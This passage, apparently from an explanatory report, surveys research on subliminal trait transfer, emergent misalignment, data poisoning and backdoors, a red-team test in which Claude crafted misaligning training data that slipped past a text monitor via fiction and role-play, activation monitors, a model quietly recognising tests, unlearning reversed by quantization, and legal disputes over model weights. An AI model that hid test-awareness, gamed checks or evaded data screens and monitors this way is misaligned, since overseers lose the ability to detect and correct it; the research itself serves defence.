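| Everything (same model) | 97% of runs | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared starting point, although it is usually far weaker. In a second family of models, OLMo, median transfer was 9.6 points when the teacher and student were the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 for the other combinations. Sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage. The advantage of same-model pairs also became inconsistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from its finished answers. Those probabilities include some for animal names, and removing the animal-name probabilities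 sharply reduced transfer in a related test.

Some of the signal is visible as a statistical pattern. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred with the same frequencies. The Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but the OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. An auditor with numbers from the unmodified model could notice that the frequencies had shifted, but would still not know that the shift indicated a preference for owls.

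In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider the effect too fragile to be a reliable channel. In their tests, it was strongest for adapters of intermediate rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt.

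Tang and colleagues produced transfer while training all the weights, so the title is overstated. The dependence on prompts is a good reason to doubt that a trait would spread widely by accident. But it also means a developer who tests the student with a different system prompt could miss a trait that appears in use.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on intentionally insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a result they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also produced the effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A security expert reading Betley's data would have noticed that the code was insecure, but might reasonably have expected the model to write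 insecure code and otherwise behave normally.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. A model can fit such data by learning to misbehave in one area or by becoming malicious in general. They found that the general solution fits the data better and is more stable when they disturb the weights. A model can learn the narrow solution only if training also penalises it for drifting from its original behaviour.

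The result also depends on what the model was like before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on test questions before any harmful fine-tuning. These activations helped predict how well aligned the model's answers to the same questions would be afterwards.

In later work, Betley and colleagues used data with no bad behaviour in it. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with now-obsolete names that Audubon used in 1838. The model began to behave as if it lived in the 19th century, even on questions unrelated to birds. They also found that training on a set of biographical facts, each harmless by itself, could make a model broadly misaligned.

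The instruction attached to an example can change what a model learns from it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used a technique called inoculation prompting, in which they trained models on undesirable answers, such as code that cheats on its tests, but added a prompt asking for that behaviour. These models learned less of the behaviour than models trained on the same answers without the added request, and they lost little of their useful ability. The technique would be hard to defend to a reviewer who judged the data by its text, because the added request makes the text look worse.

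### Scoring data by its effect on a model

If the effect depends on the model, a developer can use the model to examine the data. Researchers at Anthropic proposed a way to do this in 2025 with persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it is the difference between two averages:

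v = mean(h when the model shows the trait) − mean(h when it does not)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer. Adding or subtracting v steers the model, much as with the user traits described earlier. To score a training set, the developer compares each answer in it with the answer the model would have given without further training:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ (h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)) · v / ‖v‖

For each of the n examples, xᵢ is the prompt, yᵢ is the answer in the training set and ŷᵢ is the model's own answer. A high score predicts that training will push the model towards the trait.

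Suppose v, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8). The answer in the data gives activations of (2, 1), and the model's own answer gives (1, 0.5). The difference is (1, 0.5), so this example scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. An answer that sounds flattering would score about zero if the model already flattered users just as much.

In real chatbot conversations, the score picked out examples that a language model had read and not flagged. Some were romantic role-play, which activated the direction for flattery. Others were answers to vague questions, and training on them made the model more likely to invent facts. But the score needs a direction for each trait, so it cannot detect traits that nobody has defined.

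Checking a model's activations as it reads training data may miss subliminal data. Hadley and Gultepe looked for a teacher model's hidden preference in number lists by running the original model on them. The activations showed no sign of the preference, but the gradients, which indicate how each example would change the model during training, did correlate with it. This worked for teachers that the researchers had biased by steering their activations, which is an easier case than a bias of unknown origin. The result still suggests that auditors should measure how training would change the model, rather than only how the model responds to reading the data.

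### Practising against the screen

Anthropic tested a text monitor similar to those it uses in production by instructing Claude to write training data that would pass the monitor and make a small research model misaligned (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*). Claude could practise against the monitor. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

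The test deliberately favoured the attacker. Outsiders cannot usually practise getting past a company's screen, and the screen is only one of several defences. The test is good evidence that harmful data can pass this kind of screen, but little evidence of how often such data turns up by chance. Anthropic can also use the examples to improve the monitor.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

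A developer might test a suspicious batch of data by training a trial model on it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed how this check can fail. They instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

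Training on the Michael lists for just as many steps produced no German, so the extra training alone did not cause this. Using 20 times as many Michael lists produced at most 4%. For a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest when 30% of the lists came from the German teacher.

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a regression model. In the suspicious lists, the task of continuing numbers and the name Michael always occur together. Suppose the task is the stronger feature, so that the model's tendency to answer in German is 3a + b, where a is the weight on the task and b the weight on the name. To fit the data, 3a + b must equal 1. Training usually leads to small weights, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The name contributes only a tenth of the total, too little to produce German in a conversation unrelated to numbers.

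The clean lists contain the task but not the name, and their teacher had no instruction to use German, so they require 3a = 0. Now a must be 0 and b must be 1, which means the name alone triggers German.

Clarke and colleagues found the same effect with a more worrying trait. They trained a model on examples of a model gaming its tests, paired with an inoculation prompt. After training on those examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned, about the same as before. When the examples made up a fifth of the training data and the rest was clean, the rate was 15.7%. The rate under a normal prompt did not change, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the increase.

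The researchers used small models and datasets that they had built for the purpose. The clean data has to closely resemble the poisoned data, which must include a minimum number of examples. A company's mixed training data often won't meet those conditions, though fine-tuning sets with a uniform format could meet them by accident.

The experiments suggest that harm can depend on the combination of data and model. The same list of numbers can increase one student model's preference for owls and reduce another's, and a batch that is harmless alone can plant a backdoor when mixed with other data. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality if the source includes everything that went into the trained model: the starting weights, the rest of the data and the prompts. A reviewer who reads one dataset sees only part of that source.

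### Leaving dangerous topics out

The best evidence for controlling training data concerns what models know. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. Their strict filter deleted any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. A gentler version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage, and removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

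The filtered models did no better than chance when tests of the unwanted knowledge didn't list possible answers, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

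One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text. It quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge in models trained on filtered data. This difference matters most for models with public weights, because their developers cannot monitor or withdraw the copies.

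The filtered models could still answer questions about a relevant passage when the researchers put it in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped there, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person without the model could also use a search tool to find dangerous text. They suggest that a company running a model on its own servers could use the model's ability to draw on supplied text to control use, by giving a database of the removed material only to vetted users.

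The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker with more time and data could go further. The tests measured harmless knowledge as a stand-in for weapons expertise, in models much smaller than today's best. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains in its training data.

Filtering works here because the topic is visible in the text and a model needs many documents to learn it, so a few missed documents probably do little harm. A backdoor can take far fewer documents. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, planted simple backdoors in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights using 250 malicious documents, regardless of the size of the training set. A filter that catches 99.9% of a million bad documents would still let 1,000 through. A topic filter would also miss harmless-looking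 data such as lists of numbers or the names of birds.

Anthropic also lists a follow-up, *Beyond Data Filtering*, in which researchers train a model so that dangerous knowledge ends up in a known subset of its weights. The developer can delete those weights after training. This moves the control from the source data to the weights derived from it, although the developer still has to plan it before training.

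### Watching the model at work

A developer who cannot predict what training data will do can look for its effects after training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a method for turning a model's activations into text. In their tests, automated investigators with this tool were better at discovering what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. Auditors also used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested but did not say so.

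Companies want to use such tools on deployed models because the models' answers and written reasoning are becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Activations remain available when the written reasoning leaves something out.

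Cost also limits these tools. A company can afford to run a linear probe on every message, but not to explain every token in words. It could use probes to choose which conversations to explain, but then the explanations would never reveal a problem the probes had missed.

Accuracy is harder to judge, because nobody knows what a correct reading of a deployed model's activations would show about its intentions. False alarms are a problem even for a good monitor. Suppose one in 100,000 conversations involves real misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging one ordinary conversation in 1,000. Among ten million conversations, it would find 90 of the 100 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A company could have people or a slower model check the alarms, but it could not safely let the monitor shut down conversations by itself.

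Anthropic runs monitors in production that use tools for translating activations into text. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That is a strong reason to keep filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data. Another is that a monitor works only while the company runs the model, and someone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

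## Whether trained weights count as personal data or copies, and what must be deleted

A language model's weights are billions of numbers, not readable records. If Anna's race report was in the training data, searching the weights for her name will find nothing. But the model may produce parts of its training data word for word if given the right opening words. Regulators and judges disagree about whether the weights contain personal data or copies of people's work. Their answers affect whether a company that has to delete its training data must also delete the model.

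### Text that a model can repeat

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The chance that it continues an opening with one particular passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to that passage's tokens:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 99%, it will produce the whole passage about 61% of the time. At 90% per token, the chance is about one in 200. At 30%, which would be good guessing for ordinary prose, it is less than one in 10²⁶. A model that produces 50 tokens exactly has therefore almost certainly memorised them, unless the text is very predictable, like a list of the months.

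*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) estimated these probabilities for 50-token passages from books. The 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 appeared to have memorised most of several books and all of a few, but much less of others.

Counting only exact matches misses some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also counted passages that differed from the original by up to five small edits. In one example, the measured chance of an exact copy was zero and the chance of a near copy was 86%. Extraction risk was generally higher for larger models. *The Great Gatsby* was much easier to extract than *Orlando*, which the smaller models had barely memorised.

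Commercial chatbots can also reproduce whole books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports near-verbatim extraction of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released in early 2025. That was the extreme case, and more often a chatbot reproduced at least part of the first chapter and then diverged from the real text.

Famous books appear many times on the web, which makes a model more likely to memorise them. Anna's race report probably appears only once. Hayes and colleagues found that even web texts they could detect by membership inference were very hard to reproduce. Weights can therefore contain some training text, but not all of it.

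### Three views of personal data

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that a language model stores no personal data. Training splits text into tokens, often breaking names into fragments, and the weights record how tokens relate to each other. The commissioner thought the known extraction attacks might take more effort than the law requires anyone to consider.

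On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and Anna cannot demand that its developer erase her from the weights. She can still exercise her rights over what a chatbot says about her. The commissioner also concluded that a company may lawfully use a model even if its developer broke data protection law when training it.

The argument about fragments is weak, because a compressed file has no readable words either, yet it still contains the document. The argument about effort is better, but its strength depends on the model. A few overfitted adapters leak almost everything about who was in their training data, while some models leak very little.

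The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took that approach in Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant:

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model itself;
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not.

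Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from a model. They can ask for evidence, such as the results of membership inference and extraction tests. A developer that cannot show that its model is anonymous should expect regulators to treat it as personal data.

The Board's test fits the measurements much better than Hamburg's, though the Board did not say how small a chance counts as "insignificant". Even a one-in-a-million chance of disclosure per query would lead to about 1,000 disclosures a day in a service that answers a billion queries a day.

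In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that data in which codes replace names is not necessarily personal for everyone who holds it. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent some of them, with codes in place of names, to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the list linking the two. The comments could be personal data for the agency but not for Deloitte, if Deloitte had no reasonable means of identifying their writers. The agency still had to tell people at the outset who might receive their comments, because that duty depends on whether the agency itself could identify them.

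This ruling may help developers less than they hope. Deloitte needed a separate list to identify anyone, but a memorised sentence about Anna may include her name, so anyone who can extract it knows whom it describes. The ruling would matter more for a data centre that stores an encrypted copy of the weights and cannot run the model, because the data centre could not extract anything.

### The proposal to narrow the definition

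In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a test of this kind to the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would be personal data for an organisation only if that organisation had means of identifying the person that it was reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the Commission wanted to clarify the status of data in which names have been replaced with codes.

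The second part of the proposal goes further than the Court had. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the Court held that data can become personal for the company supplying it when the recipients can identify people. Under the proposal, the developer of a downloadable model could have argued that its duties did not depend on what users might extract from their copies.

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the change in a joint opinion in February 2026. White reports that the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

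National governments had also resisted the change since February. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that their May draft deleted the new test, and the position they agreed on 21 October keeps the old definition and adds standards for replacing names with codes. The European Parliament had not agreed its own position by then. In its *Ranking*, the privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the package's privacy rules. On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as plans in its *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage. The existing definition therefore still applies as of early December 2026.

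### Song lyrics in Munich

Copyright law raises a similar problem, because no one can infringe by keeping a copy unless a copy exists somewhere. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine well-known lyrics. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions such as "What are the lyrics of [title]?" without web search, and ChatGPT had returned the lyrics with some changes. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data.

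The regional court in Munich ruled mostly for GEMA on 11 November 2025. In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the judges compared the models' answers with the original lyrics and concluded that the models had memorised them. German law counts a work as reproduced if it is fixed in a physical form that lets people perceive it, even indirectly. The judges held that parameters meet this condition, and that GEMA did not have to identify which parameters held which song. According to the law firm CMS, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread across many parameters.

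OpenAI also relied on an exception that allows copying for text and data mining. The judges accepted that the exception covers copies made while assembling a training set. They ruled that it does not cover copies that end up in the model, because those do more than prepare for analysis.

The order forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in its models, with a penalty of up to €250,000 per breach. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* adds that the ban on storage concerns infrastructure in Germany, so server location matters. OpenAI's appeal was still pending before Munich's higher regional court on 31 July 2026, according to the German music site laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026).

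On that day the same Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno. The judgment, LG München I (2026), forbids Suno from storing six songs in Germany as parameters of its model. GEMA's evidence was less straightforward than in the first case. Its staff and lawyers entered each song's lyrics, title and style, but no melody, and picked the outputs that showed the infringement most strikingly. They entered the same prompt 176 times for one song and four times for another. Picking from many attempts makes a chance resemblance more likely, but chance is unlikely to explain a close match to a whole melody. The Suno ruling is not final either.

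### Photographs in London

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a case that Getty Images, a photo agency, had brought against Stability AI. Getty alleged that Stability had trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on millions of Getty's pictures.

Getty had dropped most of its copyright case against Stability AI by the end of the trial. It dropped the claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains. It also dropped its claim about the pictures Stable Diffusion generates, after Stability blocked the relevant prompts, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*.

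Getty's remaining claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the UK in the form of the model. UK law treats an article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed that an article can be intangible, so weights could qualify in principle. But she held that these weights neither are nor store an infringing copy, even though Stability had copied the pictures during training. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), she called them "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

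Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that Getty would put its case to the Court of Appeal that week.

### How much the pleadings explain

The two rulings look contradictory, but the parties had argued about different things.

| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the weights | They contain nine particular lyrics | They are an infringing copy because making them involved copying |
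| Does the claimant say that works are stored in them? | Yes | No |
| Main evidence | Lyrics produced in reply to simple questions | The use of Getty's pictures in training |
| First ruling | The weights contain unlawful reproductions | The weights are not an infringing copy |

Getty acknowledged that the weights do not store its pictures, as Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI the key intellectual property issues* points out. Smith therefore did not have to decide what would follow if someone could extract a particular photograph. The Munich judges did not hold that every model trained on copyrighted work is a copy of it. Under their reasoning, GEMA would have no claim over the weights of a model that had memorised none of its lyrics.

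A photo agency could bring a case more like GEMA's. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tried to extract 350,000 of the most heavily duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and recovered about 100. Even at that low rate, each recovered picture would be evidence about that picture. The technology alone does not explain why the rulings differ, since Suno's system includes a diffusion model, the type of model Stable Diffusion uses.

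Some real disagreement probably remains. A developer could quote Smith's words about patterns and features in a case about memorised text, and the Munich judges would reject that defence. The EU's Court of Justice may settle part of the question for member states. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich court pointed to a pending Hungarian case, C-250/25. An adviser to the Court has also suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from its chatbot Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. A ruling about answers would not necessarily decide whether the weights are a copy.

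Copyright and data protection law also apply to different things in a model. If a chatbot says in its own words that Anna has diabetes, it discloses personal data without copying anyone's sentence. A developer who removes every memorised passage may therefore satisfy GEMA's copyright claim and still have data protection obligations to Anna.

### Orders to destroy models

The FTC has ordered companies to destroy models because of how the companies obtained the training data, whether or not anyone can extract that data from the models. It has therefore avoided the question of what weights contain. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with orders to hand over the profits of wrongdoing.

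The order against the photo-app company Everalbum, which the FTC finalised in May 2021, was an early example. It covered the models and algorithms that Everalbum had developed with its users' data, as well as photographs and face embeddings. Several later settlements follow the same pattern:

- WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to destroy algorithms derived from data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.
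- Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, agreed in 2023 to delete customers' videos and face embeddings from before 2018, along with models and algorithms derived from videos that its staff had wrongly reviewed.
- Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, agreed in 2023 to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. It also had to tell third parties to do the same.

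These orders cover both source data and derived representations, so the companies can neither keep the models nor train new ones on the same data.

However, all of these companies settled, so no judge had to weigh the value of a model against the harm. The models were also specialised products. The orders are therefore weak evidence of what the FTC could do about a general-purpose language model that hundreds of millions of people use.

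Opinion 28/2024 similarly allows European regulators to order a developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. If that is impossible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the measure is proportionate. They may consider whether the developer could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining the model.

### Retraining without the data

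The surest way to remove Anna's record from a model is to delete the record and retrain from scratch. Researchers call this exact unlearning because the developer could have produced the resulting model without ever having her data.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a way to reduce the retraining needed to delete a record. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' answers. If Anna asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained her record.

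With 20 equal parts, one request requires retraining on about 5% of the data. But requests from different people usually fall in different parts. If there are S parts and k requests arrive at random, the expected number of models to retrain is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ)

With 20 parts and 60 deletion requests, about 19 of the small models need retraining, so the developer has to redo almost all the training. Handling the requests in one batch avoids retraining the same model repeatedly, but people wait longer for deletion. Each small model also learns from less data, which can make the combined system less accurate. The method could suit a clinic with a simple classifier, but developers of large language models generally train one model on all their data.

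Even after perfect retraining, deleted text can be extracted if someone kept the old model. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) did this by using the differences between a model's old and new versions, which doubled the extraction success rate in some tests. A company that withdraws a downloadable model cannot prevent this comparison, because it cannot recall the copies people already have.

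### Unlearning without retraining

Approximate unlearning changes an existing model instead of replacing it. One common approach trains the model to do badly on the text it should forget while still doing well on other text. If θ stands for the weights, training minimises

L_keep(θ) − λ · L_forget(θ)

L_keep is the loss on ordinary text, L_forget is the loss on the text to remove, and λ sets how much weight training gives to forgetting. The model becomes worse at everything if λ is too large, and the text remains easy to extract if it is too small.

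Unlearning takes far less computation than retraining, but the text may only be harder to reach. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's general ability. The models retained, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Rounding the weights to four bits, a common way to make a model smaller, raised the share to 83%.

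Unlearning methods move each weight only slightly to avoid damaging the model. Suppose a weight starts at 0.42 and unlearning moves it to 0.44. Rounded to one decimal place, both are 0.4, so the rounding undoes the change. A user who shrinks a model this way to fit on a laptop could therefore bring the unlearned text back by accident.

Deliberate attacks can also recover information that unlearning was meant to remove. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied unlearning to a set of facts, then fine-tuned the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. They chose independent facts, so that knowing some would not help anyone guess the others. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the facts left out of the fine-tuning, so those facts must still have been in the weights.

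Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) describe a more robust method in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They applied ordinary unlearning to a model, damaged a copy of it by adding random noise to the weights, and trained the copy to imitate the undamaged model's outputs. The copy learns the undamaged model's behavior without the knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed. On small language and arithmetic tasks, this resisted relearning about as well as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data. But it took 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining, which removes most of unlearning's advantage in speed. Adding more noise made the removal more thorough, but repairing the model then took more computation.

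The 2026 results on near copies raise another problem for checking such work, because a test that counts only exact matches can miss text that the model still reproduces almost word for word. A regulator should test for near copies and paraphrases, and repeat the tests after rounding the weights and after a little fine-tuning. Leaving data out from the start remains the stronger standard, as *Deep Ignorance* showed with its filtered models.

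A filter that blocks certain answers removes nothing from the weights. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* lists filters, licences and retraining as ways to comply with the Munich judgment, and notes that the court accepted the difficulty of removing data from a trained model. But if the parameters are the unlawful copy, a filter can prevent only the separate infringement that occurs when the lyrics appear in answers. OpenAI would still need a licence, a model without the lyrics, or servers outside Germany.

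### When destroying a model is proportionate

Suppose a developer trained a language model on 15 trillion tokens, including Anna's 500-token race report, which it had no right to use. Her report is one part in 30 billion of the data. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Destroying a comparable model over one report would take a useful service from millions of people and waste everything the developer had learned from data it used lawfully. If tests show that nobody can extract her report, deleting it from the dataset and leaving it out of the next model seems enough.

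The share of the data is a poor guide by itself, though. Five hundred tokens about someone's health can do serious harm if the model repeats them, while a million pages that left no recoverable trace may do none. It is better to consider what people can extract, how much harm it could do, and what a replacement would cost. If a clinic wrongly used 50 patients' messages to fine-tune a chatbot, it should normally delete the adapter and train a new one, because training one costs little and a small, overfitted adapter may reveal who the patients were.

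Whether a model should be deleted also depends on the reason for the order. If the aim is to protect Anna from disclosure, a model shown to disclose nothing meets it. But the FTC's orders are also meant to stop companies from profiting from data they took wrongly, and a company can still profit from a model that passes disclosure tests. If regulators destroyed only cheap models, a company could protect its model by spending more on it before anyone noticed the violation. On the other hand, Li (2022) warns in *Algorithmic Destruction* that destroying models could hurt small startups most. A fine based on what the company gained could remove the profit while avoiding both problems and letting users keep the model.

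For a general-purpose model, a deadline is often a reasonable compromise. The developer deletes the source data now, blocks the affected answers, and leaves the data out of the next version. Developers replace their models often enough for this to work. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025, before the Munich court had ruled on it. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal includes a similar compromise for sensitive data that a developer finds in a model. The developer would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

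This compromise fails for weights that anyone can download, because users can switch off a filter and keep the old version. Checks on such a model therefore have to happen before its release.

A developer can also reduce the later need for deletion by training with differential privacy and a small ε, so that removing Anna's record would change the model little. This is practical for some small models, but hard to do for a leading language model without making it worse. It is much easier to keep a record of which datasets went into which models, adapters and distilled copies. Without that record, a company ordered to delete everything derived from Anna's data may not know what that includes.
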